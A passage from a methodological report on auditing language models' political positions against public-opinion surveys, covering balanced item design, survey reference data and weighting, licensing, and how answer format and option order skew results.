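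A better remedy is to ask about each policy in both directions. For example, a model could rate its agreement with "The federal minimum wage should rise to $15" and with "The federal minimum wage should stay below $15." Let s be the model's support for the increase and b its tendency to agree with any statement. Its agreement is then s + b with the first statement and −s + b with the second. Half the difference between the two scores is s, and their average is b. If a model averages +2 on the first statement and 0 on the second, both s and b are 1.

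This assumes that the bias is equally strong for both wordings, which may not be true. Surveys have also usually asked only one of the two wordings. The auditor can compare the model with the public on that wording, use the reversed one as a check, and flag any item with a large b.

### Contested issues and matters of consensus

Some statements in the Political Compass Test concern live disputes, such as whether the death penalty should be an option for the most serious crimes. Others don't, including "Our race has many superior qualities, compared with other races" and the claim that people with serious inheritable disabilities should not be allowed to reproduce. Törnberg and Schimmel code agreement with either of these as right-wing, so a model that rejects them scores further left. A model also scores further left if it agrees that governments should penalise businesses that mislead the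 public, which many conservatives would accept.

Suppose a model gives the left-wing answer to ten contested items and the right-wing answer to ten others. If the auditor adds ten statements like the one about race and the model rejects them all, its share of left-wing answers rises from 50% to 67% (20 of 30), even though its answers to the contested items haven't changed.

Milder items can cause a similar problem. *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) compared the answers of left-wing and right-wing survey respondents on sensitive questions. On every item where one answer was more socially desirable, that answer was also more left-leaning, though the gap between the two groups varied widely. A model could therefore look left-wing on such items partly because its training favours inoffensive answers.

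*MÖVE* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for the German public sector, separated party positions from constitutional values. One test used Wahl-O-Mat statements from four federal elections to measure whether models knew the parties' positions. Another covered eight values from the German constitution, including human dignity and the rule of law. The Wahl-O-Mat test did not measure the models' own positions, but an opinion audit could separate its questions in the same way.

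An auditor can reasonably call an issue contested if at least a quarter of the reference population takes each side, as with the $15 minimum wage. The exact threshold is a judgement, and the auditor should publish it. Questions with a well-established factual answer belong in a separate test of accuracy, even if the public is divided on them.

An issue can also be contested without being partisan, if it splits the public evenly and divides each party in the same way. Selecting only the items with the largest partisan gaps would remove such issues and make politics look more one-dimensional than it is.

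### National scope and outdated items

The Political Compass Test has been online since 2001, and Debevc and colleagues found no sign that its statements had changed substantially. They point out that the test's centre need not match average opinion in any present-day country. The Pew items that Törnberg and Schimmel gave to models in April 2026 were newer but still dated from 2017 to 2021.

Precise questions are better than vague ones, but they should be replaced regularly because they tend to go out of date fastest. Van Camp and colleagues recommend concrete statements, and give the closure of all nuclear power plants by the end of 2015 as a good example. That statement is unusable now that the date has passed. A vaguer one, such as that pollution should be tackled, would last longer but reveal little, because people can agree with it while wanting different policies.

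Each country also needs its own list of issues. The death penalty is still debated in the United States, whereas every member of the European Union has abolished it. A few questions can be the same everywhere, but a German audit of translated American questions would mostly show where models stand in American politics.

### Results for each issue before a summary score

Even within one country, a single left-right score can fail. *Issue-Specific Polarization and Cohesion in a Multi-Party Legislature* (2026) notes that one dimension accounts for most of the variation in US congressional votes. But when the study applied one-dimensional models to a multi-party legislature, they estimated inconsistent positions for two of the parties.

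A score near the centre is particularly hard to interpret. Debevc and colleagues found that Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, landed near the centre of the Political Compass. Its most likely answer was "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree" on 79% of the economic items, but those answers leaned left exactly as often as chance would predict. The central score came from averaging strong answers that had little to do with the statements, not from moderate positions.

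An audit should report each issue separately. It can then add a summary score, with a list of the items it includes.

### Finding items that separate models

Item response theory is a statistical method for estimating respondents' positions and the properties of questions at the same time. For an item with two answers, a common version gives the probability of the right-wing answer as

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

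Here θ is the respondent's position, with higher values further right. The item's location, b (unrelated to the b above), is the position where both answers are equally likely. Its discrimination, a, measures how sharply the probability of each answer changes around that point.

An item with b = 0 and a = 2 clearly separates a model at θ = −0.5 from one at θ = 0.5, because they give the right-wing answer 27% and 73% of the time. If a is only 0.2, the figures are 48% and 52%. If a is 2 but b is 4, both are below 0.1%, because nearly everyone at these positions rejects the statement. The statement about racial superiority would probably behave like this.

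Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, applied the method to 105 items reviewed by eight experts and peers. They trained liberal and conservative versions of Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-3.5, and collected 105 responses per item from each of these versions and from the two original models. They first estimated how likely a model was to avoid answering, then estimated the lean of the answers it did give, so that refusals did not count as moderate answers. They concluded that the original models often avoided taking a side.

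The 630 responses per item came from only six models, so they contain much less information than answers from 630 different people. Four of the six were deliberately partisan, and items that separate partisan models may not separate ordinary ones. Even a panel of 30 models is small for estimating two numbers per item. Survey respondents can provide a larger sample, but an item that separates people well won't necessarily separate models well.

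A more basic problem with choosing the whole questionnaire by item response theory is that it would drop questions on which all models agree. If all 30 models favoured a $15 minimum wage, for example, the question would not help distinguish between them, but an audit should still report their unanimous support for a policy that 38% of Americans opposed. Item response theory is useful for building a summary scale and spotting faulty questions, but the per-issue results should include the unanimous ones.

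Repeating some items can also connect successive versions of an audit. *What Societies Are Polarized About* (2026), a study of political attitudes in 155 countries, used items that appeared in more than one survey to place respondents on common scales. Its model multiplies an item's slope by a respondent's position, so swapping left and right reverses both signs and leaves the fit unchanged. A set of items with no link to the others can therefore end up reversed. To prevent this, the study set each item's direction before fitting the model. An auditor who replaces old items should keep some of them and record each item's direction.

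### An example grid

The grid below, for an audit of American federal policy, has 12 issues with two items each. For each issue, agreement is the expected left-wing answer to one item and the expected right-wing answer to the other, so the list is balanced within every issue.

| Issue | Agreement expected from the left | Agreement expected from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Work | Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | Ban compulsory union fees nationwide |
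| Taxes | Raise income tax on earnings above $400,000 | Abolish the federal estate tax |
| Health care | Create a government insurance plan open to everyone | Repeal the Affordable Care Act |
| Immigration | Give legal status to people who came illegally as children | Halve legal immigration |
| Abortion | Guarantee access to abortion in federal law | Ban abortion nationwide after 15 weeks |
| Guns | Ban the sale of semi-automatic rifles | Make every state honour other states' concealed-carry permits |
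| Crime | Abolish the federal death penalty | Send the National Guard to cities with high crime rates |
| Energy | Ban new coal-fired power plants | Allow new oil drilling off the California coast |
| Education | Cancel $10,000 of each borrower's federal student debt | Give parents public money for private school fees |
| Defence and diplomacy | Cut the military budget by 10% | Leave the United Nations |
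| Elections | Elect the president by national popular vote | Require proof of citizenship to register to vote |
| Civil rights | Let universities consider race in admissions | Bar transgender girls from girls' school sports |

With a reversed version of each item, this makes 48 statements. Each is a candidate until the auditor finds a suitable survey question for it, and the survey's wording then replaces the wording here. Some items may have to be dropped because too few people hold one of the positions. For instance, the item on leaving the United Nations has to go if fewer than a quarter of Americans want to leave. Statements with broad consensus can form a separate block that is not counted in the political score.

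The choice of 12 issues is a judgement, as is giving them equal weight. Some voting advice applications give important issues more statements, which is also defensible. To see how much the selection matters, the auditor can average each item with its reverse, then recalculate the summary score using only one item per issue, in all 2^12 (4,096) possible ways. If the models' ranking often changes across these versions, the summary score is too sensitive to the selection to publish.

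The auditor should fix the list before querying any model in the panel, using a procedure such as this:

1. Publish the domain, the sources, the thresholds and the full list of candidate items.
2. Remove items that fail the published criteria. If more than one candidate remains for a place in the grid, choose at random.
3. Set each item's direction from survey answers. Items that don't divide the left from the right stay in the per-issue results but not in the summary score.
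4. Test the format on models outside the panel, then publish a dated final version.
5. After that, drop an item only for a reason stated in advance, such as a change in the law, and report the results with and without it. New items wait for the next version.

The random choice in step 2 is useful because auditors already know from earlier studies how models tend to answer. Even without querying the panel, they could pick the items most likely to produce the result they expect.

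## Which survey data can serve as the reference?

Each statement in the example grid needs a matching survey question answered by people who represent a known population. Many polls don't meet this requirement. A news site's poll of its own readers, for example, describes only the readers who chose to take part.

### What makes a survey usable

The usual safeguard is a probability sample, in which each member of the population has a known chance of selection. Pew Research Center uses this method to recruit its American Trends Panel, a group of US adults who take its surveys repeatedly. Pew's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) describes the procedure for Wave 198, the August 2026 survey. Pew writes to random households on the US Postal Service's address list, which covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, and selects the adult in each household with the next birthday.

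Of the 5,602 panel members Pew selected for Wave 198, 92% completed it. But the response rate to the original recruitment surveys was only 12%. Of the respondents Pew invited to the panel, 74% agreed to join, and 40% of those were still active in August. Multiplying the four rates gives a cumulative response rate of about 3%.

The people who remain could differ from everyone else. Pew therefore weights each respondent to align the sample with the population on characteristics such as age, education, race, religion, party and 2024 vote. Weights can't correct for differences that are unrelated to these characteristics.

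An auditor also needs the exact question and answer options, because the model has to receive the same ones. Microdata, the anonymised answers of individual respondents, are useful because the auditor can use them to calculate a distribution for any group, such as Republicans under 30. Published tables only cover the groups the pollster chose. The fieldwork should be recent, and the terms of use must allow the auditor to publish the results.

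### The main candidates

| Survey | Who takes part | Recent fieldwork | Access and reuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| American Trends Panel (Pew) | 5,166 US adults in Wave 198 | August 2026 | Microdata some time after each wave, with a free account; its own terms of use |
| General Social Survey | Roughly 3,000 to 4,000 US adults | 2024 | Free microdata |
| American National Election Studies | Several thousand US citizens of voting age | 2024 election | Free microdata with registration |
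| Cooperative Election Study | About 60,000 US adults | 2024 | Free microdata |
| World Values Survey | 66 countries, about 1,000 people or more in each | 2017–2022 (wave 7) | Free microdata for non-commercial use |
| European Social Survey | About 30 European countries, usually 1,000 to 3,000 people in each | 2023–24 (round 11) | Free microdata for non-commercial use |
| Global Attitudes Survey (Pew) | 42,151 adults in 36 countries | February to May 2026 | Microdata for 2025, with a free account; republication in excerpts only |
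| Afrobarometer | Nearly 40 African countries, 1,200 or 2,400 adults in each | 2024–25 (round 10) | Free microdata |

Releases and licences change, so an auditor should confirm both on the producer's site. This matters most for the non-Pew surveys, because their rows describe usual practice.

Pew Research Center asks about current disputes more often than the other survey sources, but its newest results come without microdata. *American Trends Panel Wave 168*, from April 2025, is among the more recent files available. *American Trends Panel Wave 161*, from January and February 2025, covers general politics. For later results, such as those on legal immigration from November 2025, an auditor may have to use the percentages Pew publishes for all adults and for each party.

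The same delay affects the global survey. News Times' *New survey finds decline in trust of US among key allies* (2026) reports the size of the 2026 round, while Pew Research Center's *Spring 2025 Survey Data* provides microdata for the 25 countries surveyed in 2025.

The Cooperative Election Study's advantage is its size. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) found 84 suitable questions on political issues in its 2022 edition and could split the respondents into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. The survey's weakness is that most respondents come from an opt-in online panel, and the organisers match them statistically to the population rather than selecting them at random.

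Few surveys are large enough for detailed comparisons between groups. In *SIMBENCH*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) combined 20 datasets to test how well models predict people's answers. They judged only five large enough to give reliable results for groups such as people aged 30 to 49: Afrobarometer, the European Social Survey, Latinobarómetro, the International Social Survey Programme and OpinionQA. Even those were too small for groups defined by two traits, such as women aged 30 to 49.

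For the example grid, the American Trends Panel is a reasonable first choice, and the Cooperative Election Study, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies can fill gaps. This order is a judgement, and the auditor should fix both it and the list of items in advance.

### How OpinionQA was built and what it found

OpinionQA shows how much editing a survey needs before a model can answer it. Santurkar and colleagues took its 1,498 questions from 15 waves of Pew's American Trends Panel, run between April 2017 and July 2021. Each wave had between 2,524 and 10,221 respondents.

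The researchers changed the survey questions as little as they could. They rewrote questions that referred to an earlier one, because the model would see each question alone. They dropped questions whose wording depended on the respondent's previous answer. Pew often asks one question about a list of things, such as how much money or exercise affects a person's happiness, so they made each item a separate question.

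They then used Pew's weights to calculate the answers of the whole sample and of 60 groups. Twelve traits define the groups, including age, income, party, religion and how often people attend religious services.

OpinionQA has 155 questions on attitudes to gender and 113 on news and social media, but only 19 on immigration and four on abortion. It also includes a question about how many of the guns in the respondent's home are kept loaded, which a model can't meaningfully answer. An audit of issue positions should therefore select questions from OpinionQA rather than average over all of them.

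In 2023, Santurkar and colleagues scored how closely the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all now obsolete, matched those of the US public. All 60 demographic groups in the study were closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models matched the public about as well as Democrats and Republicans matched each other on climate change.

The base models were closest to lower-income people, moderates, Protestants and Catholics. OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closer to liberal, well-educated and high-income people. These groups resembled the workers OpenAI had paid to rate its models' replies. Almost none of those workers were aged 65 or over, and all nine models matched that age group poorly. The resemblance suggests that these workers influenced the models' answers, but the study didn't test this directly.

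One instruction-tuned model, text-davinci-003, typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. Its approval rating for Joe Biden, for example, was over 99%. Its answers resembled the most common answers among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the disagreement within each group. On religion, however, its answers were closest to those of conservatives.

Telling the models to answer as members of a particular group usually brought their answers somewhat closer to the group's, but the models still matched some groups better than others.

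### From one country to many

*Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the approach to other countries. Its dataset, GlobalOpinionQA, has 2,556 questions, 2,203 from Pew's global surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. The researchers gave the questions to one model from Anthropic, where they worked.

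The model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They were also much less varied than people's answers. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important, 41% of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose a strong economy, whereas the model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%.

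Asking how someone from a given country would answer moved the model's answers towards those of people in that country, sometimes too far. When the researchers asked how a Russian would judge sex between unmarried adults, the model gave a 74% probability to "morally unacceptable", but only about 31% of Russians had chosen that answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers most similar to those of people who speak these languages.

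Anyone can download GlobalOpinionQA, but it leaves out information an auditor needs. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), the file contains each question, its options, its source and the percentage of people in each country who chose each option. It has no columns for the year or the number of respondents, so an auditor can't tell from the file alone how old an answer is or how large its margin of error might be. The file also can't be used to study groups within a country, because it gives only country-level percentages.

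Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, used 144 questions from the World Values Survey itself to compare eight models, five of them open-weight, with people in 66 countries. They asked each model to give a percentage for every answer option. This arguably measures the model's prediction of how people would answer as much as its own answers.

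On a scale from 0 to 1, the open-weight DeepSeek-R1 scored about 0.90 for the United States and 0.79 for Egypt and Myanmar. Although a Chinese company developed the model, it scored only 0.82 for China when the questions were in English, and 0.85 when they were in the survey's official Chinese translation.

High scores can be misleading when a country's opinions are close to the world average. DeepSeek-R1 scored almost as well for Chile as for the United States, but the average answers across all survey respondents matched Chilean opinion even better than the model's answers did. Liu and colleagues therefore concluded that the model under-represented Chilean opinion.

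Comparing answers one question at a time can also hide differences in how answers to different questions are related. Williams, Weeber and colleagues (*Beyond Marginal Distributions*, 2026) tested this with 193 questions and ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. They calculated whether groups that scored high on one question also tended to score high on another, and compared this pattern in people and models. A small model came closer to people's answers on individual questions when it was further trained on text by members of each group than when it was instructed to answer as that group. The instructions reproduced the pattern across questions slightly better, but neither method reproduced it well.

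### Weights and margins of error

Suppose half of a survey's respondents are graduates, but graduates make up 35% of the population. If 70% of the graduates and 50% of the others favour a policy, the unweighted result is 60%. To correct for the overrepresentation of graduates, the pollster gives each graduate a weight of 0.35/0.5 = 0.7 and everyone else a weight of 0.65/0.5 = 1.3. The weighted result is 0.35 × 70% + 0.65 × 50% = 57%.

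Researchers don't always use survey weights. Durmus et al. and Liu et al. count every respondent equally, dividing the number of people in each country who chose an option by the number who answered. Hu et al. and Williams et al. use weights where the survey provides them. Weighting is the better practice, particularly when a pollster has deliberately interviewed extra members of a small group, as Pew did with Asian Americans in Wave 198.

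Weighting makes a sample less precise, because some people's answers count more than others'. The design effect, d, measures the loss. If p is the share of people who gave an answer and n is the number of respondents, the 95% margin of error is approximately

1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n).

With 1,000 respondents, a share near 50% and no design effect (d = 1), the 95% margin of error is ±3.1 percentage points. A design effect of 1.5 increases it to ±3.8 points.

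Pew Research Center reports a margin of error of 1.6 points for the 5,166 respondents to Wave 198. The formula gives 1.4 points without a design effect, so the design effect must be about 1.4. The sample is therefore about as precise as a simple random sample of 3,750 people. Margins are much larger for small groups, such as 7.5 points for the 252 respondents born in 2001 or later.

International samples are often small too. *ACE-Align* (2026), a study of models' cultural values, had 2,596 World Values Survey respondents from the United States and 1,000 from Chile after data cleaning. The margins of error for these samples are 1.9 and 3.1 points, before accounting for any design effect.

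These margins can change which of two models looks closer to the public. Suppose 54% of 1,000 respondents favour a policy and the design effect is 1.5, so the true share is probably between 50% and 58%. One model favours the policy in 50% of its answers and another in 60%. The first is closer to the survey result, but if the true share is 57%, the second is closer to the public. An auditor therefore shouldn't rank the two models on this question. The margin matters much less for a model that always gives the same answer, because that model is far from every share in the range.

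### Missing answers and changes of method

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) groups people who said "don't know" or refused to answer on the phone with those who left the question blank online. An auditor therefore can't tell from such data how many people were undecided.

Santurkar and colleagues left refusals out of the distribution, while some of the questions in GlobalOpinionQA keep "don't know" as an option. If 45% of people favour a policy, 35% oppose it and 20% don't know, removing the last group leaves a split of 56% to 44%. A model that divides its answers the same way would appear to match the public exactly, even though one person in five had no opinion. The clearest solution is to compare the distributions among those who answered and report the share without an answer separately, for both people and models.

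The problem is worse for comparisons across countries or years. Pew Research Center (2026) puts some earlier results from India, Bangladesh and Thailand in separate tables because the share of people who didn't answer had changed too much for a direct comparison.

Pollsters also reach people in different ways. For the 2025 global survey, Pew Research Center's *NATO Viewed Favorably Across 13 Member Nations* (2025) lists phone interviews in 13 countries, including Germany and Japan, and face-to-face interviews in ten, including India and Nigeria. Australians mostly answered through an online panel that also allowed other methods. In Greece, interviews were in person before 2021 and by phone afterwards (Pew Research Center, 2025).

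People may give more socially acceptable answers to an interviewer than on a screen. A model could therefore look closer to Indians than to Australians on a sensitive issue partly because only the Indians were answering an interviewer. An auditor can't remove this effect without an experiment that compares the survey methods, but can record the method used in each country and avoid drawing conclusions from small differences.

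### Old answers and new models

By December 2026, the answers in OpinionQA were between five and ten years old. Some of its questions have changed meaning. One asks whether racist remarks have become more common "since President Trump was elected". In 2019 that could only mean the 2016 election, but a model answering in 2026 might interpret it as the 2024 one.

*Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* (2025) used even older data, comparing models with a 2013 Pew survey. In August 2026, *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) still relied on the World Values Survey from 2017 to 2022, which is understandable because few sources cover so many countries with the same questions.

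Public opinion can move enough within a year to reverse an audit's result. The share of Americans who called illegal immigration a very big problem fell from 48% at the start of 2025 to 36% in November. A model that gave this answer 40% of the time would have been 8 points below the public at the start of the year and 4 points above it in November.

Liu and colleagues tested whether a survey's age matters, using 75 questions that appeared in the last three waves of the World Values Survey. The models' answers were closest to those people gave in the most recent wave. This supports using the newest survey available, though even that wave ended in 2022.

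An auditor comparing a model with the people who use it now should use current survey answers. Someone studying where a model's positions came from might instead use answers from the years when its training text was written. Both should report the fieldwork date next to the result. For the example grid, a sensible rule would be to accept questions up to three years old, and older ones only if a newer survey shows that opinion has barely changed. The three-year limit is a judgement, and under it the $15 minimum wage question from 2021 would need such a survey.

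Recent data also reduce the risk that the model saw the results in training. Gong and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in their study, which tested a model with training data up to October 2023 on a survey released in March of that year. The risk is greatest when researchers ask a model to estimate percentages, because it could recall them, and smaller when they ask for the model's own answer.

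### Permission to republish

Free access to a dataset doesn't always include the right to share it. Pew Research Center's *Terms of Use* (2018) allows people to analyse its survey datasets and publish excerpts, but not to publish all or most of the data. They must credit Pew, state that Pew is not responsible for the analysis, and avoid implying that Pew endorses a policy or party. The American Trends Panel has separate terms, which auditors need to read before using its microdata.

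Archives can add their own conditions, so the conditions on a survey may depend on where the auditor downloads it. The *Terms of Use* of ICPSR, a large American archive, prohibit redistribution without written agreement, except for some sharing between authorised users.

Derived datasets have licences as well. Anthropic released GlobalOpinionQA under a Creative Commons licence that prohibits commercial use and requires anyone who shares an adapted version to use the same licence. A company would need permission or another source to include these questions in a paid product.

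Auditors can usually avoid these problems by publishing the percentages for the questions they used, the survey's name and date, and the code that calculated the percentages. Other researchers can then download the microdata under their own accounts and check the results. If the questions make up a large part of a survey, auditors should still ask the producer before publishing the percentages.

### Legislators and parties as references

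In psychological testing, a raw score means little until it is compared with the scores of a representative sample, which Ye and colleagues call a norm group. A model's norm group could be, for example, members of the public who answered a survey, or politicians. The choice can change the result considerably, as it did when Aldahoul and colleagues compared models with both members of Congress and ordinary voters.

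Legislators' votes are public and cover real decisions. But a vote can reflect party discipline or a compromise between several measures, and bills rarely use the wording of a survey question. Voting advice applications, such as Switzerland's Smartvote, avoid the wording problem because candidates answer the same questions as voters.

Parties differ from both because each gives one official answer to a statement, as in Germany's Wahl-O-Mat. The auditor therefore has no distribution to match and can only report how often a model agrees with each party. There is also no sampling error. Voters can easily understand this comparison, but it doesn't measure disagreement among a party's supporters.

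The public is the most suitable reference for finding out whose opinions a model resembles. Parties and legislators are better for showing where a model would stand in an election or a parliament. An auditor can report both comparisons but shouldn't combine them in one score.

### Whether models should match the public

There are serious arguments for wanting a model to match the public closely. Durmus and colleagues warn that a model that over-represents some opinions could spread one dominant worldview and make people's beliefs more alike. Liu and colleagues worry that a few countries' opinions could dominate products used around the world. Since no model can match every country at once, they propose the average distribution of human answers as a plausible target.

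The public's views would also be a more democratically legitimate default for a model than the views of a small group of paid raters. Training will probably give a model some default positions whether or not its developer intends it. If these come from such a group, as the 2023 results for OpenAI's models suggest, people who were never chosen to speak for anyone influence the answers that millions receive.

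But a model that matched the public perfectly would give each person a one-sided answer, with the side determined by chance. If 100 people asked it about the $15 minimum wage, it would answer "favour" to about 62 of them and "oppose" to the rest. A model that explained the arguments and declined to choose might serve them better, but it would produce no distribution of answers to score.

A model that matched the public would also copy its prejudices. Santurkar and colleagues give this as a reason not to treat a high score as desirable in itself, noting that matching some groups could reproduce racist views. It is also unclear which public a model should match. A German user might reasonably object to a world average whether it weights countries equally, which gives Mongolia as much influence as India, or people equally, which gives Mongolia almost none.

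The case for representativeness is strongest when a model stands in for survey respondents. Gong and colleagues, for example, study whether models could help pollsters estimate the opinions of people who are hard to reach, and in that use a mismatch is an error. For a general chatbot, the democratic argument is a good reason to find out whose views the default answers resemble, but it doesn't show that developers should make the model imitate the majority. They could also reduce the lean by having the model take fewer positions. An audit should therefore describe the match, for example as "closer to Democrats than to Republicans on nine of 12 issues", rather than grade it.

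## How can wording, option order and answer format be kept from deciding the result?

An auditor can get a model's answer to a survey question by reading the probabilities of the option letters, by having the model choose an option many times and counting the choices, or by letting it reply freely and classifying the reply. These methods can give different results for the same model, and changing the order of the options can also change the result.

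### Reading the option letters

Reading the letter probabilities after "Answer:", as in the earlier gun example, gives the whole response distribution in one pass through the model, without sampling noise. *Look at the Text* (2024) explains that the method suits base models because they follow instructions poorly, which makes their free text hard to interpret.

Open weights make this method more dependable. Many hosted services return probabilities for only the most likely tokens, which may leave out some answer options. With a downloaded model, the auditor can read every option's probability, restrict the output to valid options, or insert the start of a reply, such as "My answer is", before reading the probabilities.

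Letter probabilities work less well for instruction-tuned models. A model may start its reply with "Sure" or a refusal, and the letter probabilities then describe an answer it would not have written. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave six Llama 2 and Mistral models 414 OpinionQA questions, each in ten option orders. The most likely letter differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained only part of the gap. In five of the six models, the written answers also changed less than the most likely letters when the options were reordered.

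A sample answer in the prompt can make the answer letters even less reliable. Llama 2 70B's most likely letter was C about 85% of the time when the prompt contained a dummy question ending in "Answer: C", compared with 32% when the prompt had no example and instructed the model to start with a letter.

Newer models' answers also change with option order and lettering. In *Survey Response Generation*, Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) compared eight ways of getting an answer from ten Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 3 models. They reversed the options and added or removed the letters, then measured how well the answers agreed, using a kappa where 1 is perfect agreement. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, reading the answer from letter probabilities scored 0.27, while making the model write one of the valid options scored 0.74. No method scored above 0.34 for models with 1 to 3 billion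 parameters. The study tested how stable each method is when models predict the answers of people described in the prompt. It did not measure the models' own positions.

### Sampling a forced choice

For instruction-tuned models, a better default is to ask for one option and nothing else, repeat the question, and count the written answers. The counts depend on the temperature, T. Sampling software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. At T = 1, a model that gives two options 55% and 45% picks them in those proportions. At T = 0.5 the split becomes 60% to 40%, and at T = 0 the model always picks the more likely option. An auditor should use T = 1 to measure the model's own distribution, or the service's default temperature to measure what users see.

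Counting answers also adds sampling error. If the true share is 60%, the 95% margin of error is about ±19 percentage points with 25 answers, ±10 with 100 and ±5 with 400.

A model's answers often vary little from call to call. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a test with 20 OpinionQA questions and five personas per question. In 57 of the 100 combinations, all 50 calls produced the same answer.

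Such consistency does not show how strongly a model holds a position. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 on knowledge questions. The instruction-tuned versions were right more often, but their probabilities were a worse guide to which answers were correct. A 99% probability on "favour" is therefore best read as the chance that the model will write that answer.

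### Free replies and models that reason

A free reply is closer to what a user would see, but a person or a program has to classify it. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open-weight models on ten political topics with both multiple-choice and free-text answers, and used three of the seven to judge the free text. The two sets of scores correlated at 0.58 and fell on the same side of the scale in 70.6% of cases.

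Some of that disagreement probably comes from the judging. Any two judges put a reply in the same category (for, against or neutral) only 70% to 78% of the time. The judges' median score was on the same side as the human consensus for 80.5% of a sample of 200 replies.

*Whose Side Are You On?* (Osman, Kutlu and colleagues, 2026) combines multiple-choice questions and free replies to measure models' reactions to politicians' social media posts. The researchers asked about each post in five multiple-choice wordings and collected two free replies. They treated the multiple-choice answers as reliable if at least four agreed and none took the opposite side, then dropped cases where these answers conflicted with the free replies. This gives cleaner data, but an audit of issue positions should keep such cases and label them "no stable position", because instability is also a finding.

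When a model reasons before answering, its first token is the start of the reasoning, so the auditor has to let the model finish and then record its final answer. By then the reasoning may have settled the choice, so the letter probabilities at the end don't show how often the model would reach a different answer. The auditor can measure that by repeating the whole process, including the reasoning.

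Reasoning can also reduce refusals and other off-target answers. In *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), these fell from 116 to 44 in 3,160 samples for Mistral 7B, with smaller reductions for a Gemma and a Llama model. But reasoning doesn't necessarily make the answers more like people's. Ahnert and colleagues found no consistent improvement when they turned it on in two Qwen 3 models.

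### The 43-model census study

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, showed how much answer letters and option order can affect a survey result. The final version, from 2024, covers 43 models that are now old, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 and GPT-4. They asked the models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly survey, on subjects such as sex, health insurance and income. They compared the probability each model gave to each answer letter with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

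The spread of base models' answers barely depended on the question. For example, Americans split almost evenly between male and female, but most answer "no" when asked whether they have given birth in the past year. The models' answers were about equally spread on both questions.

To find out why, the researchers presented the options in every possible order while keeping the letters alphabetical. (They limited the number of orders for long questions and for OpenAI's models.) A model with no preference for a letter or position would choose A with an average probability of 1/k, where k is the number of options. They defined A-bias as the difference:

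A-bias = P("A") − 1/k.

Every model had a substantial bias toward answer A. It was strongest in models with up to a few billion parameters, some of which answered A almost regardless of the question. Instruction tuning didn't noticeably reduce it.

In this test A was always the first option, so the researchers also shuffled letters and positions separately. They found both letter bias and position bias, and letter bias was more common. When they replaced the letter B with I, small models favoured I, which the researchers attribute to "A" and "I" often beginning English sentences. Using letters such as R, S and N reduced the letter bias somewhat but increased the position bias, so relabelling the options isn't enough.

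### Correcting for order

The usual correction is to average over orders. Suppose an auditor asks a model whether it favours or opposes a $15 minimum wage and reads these probabilities:

| Order | P("A") | P("B") | Share for "favour" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A = favour, B = oppose | 0.80 | 0.20 | 80% |
| A = oppose, B = favour | 0.60 | 0.40 | 40% |

The adjusted share for "favour" is (80% + 40%)/2 = 60%. The A-bias is (0.80 + 0.60)/2 − 0.5 = 0.20. An auditor who used only one order would have reported either 80% in favour of the increase or 60% against it.

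Averaging the results from both option orders doesn't recover a position that the bias has hidden. A model that always answers A gets an average of 50% to 50%, the same as a model that is evenly split in both orders. The auditor should therefore publish the result for each order next to the average.

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the answer options, the base models' answers became almost uniform on every question. For the small models, the averaging itself explains much of this, because it spreads any preference for the letter A across all the options. Many of the larger base models were already close to uniform before averaging.

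The instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but instruction tuning tended to bring answers closer to the census only in models with more than 70 billion parameters. Even these models' answers remained closer to a uniform distribution. GPT-4 came closest to the census, but its answers were closer to the census than to a uniform distribution on only six of the 25 questions.

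These questions ask for personal facts, and a language model has no sex or income, so an even split is a reasonable answer. But opinion questions from Pew and the World Values Survey produced similar results.

The finding also offers a simpler explanation for some of Santurkar and colleagues' results. Nearly uniform answers seem to match whichever groups are most evenly divided. In the Pew data, these include the low-income, moderate, Protestant and Catholic groups that the base models matched best. Auditors can check for this by scoring a uniform responder, an imaginary respondent that gives every option equal probability, alongside the models.

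### Whether current models still answer evenly

More recent studies use different tests, and most find that instruction-tuned models now have the opposite problem. *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?* (2026) tested models including Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B. Without a persona, the models chose only a few of the options, whatever the temperature. On a six-question psychological scale, 60% of the answers were at the midpoint, and none were the second or fourth of the five options. The spread of answers, measured as entropy, was 1.24 bits, compared with 2.20 for people and a maximum of 2.32.

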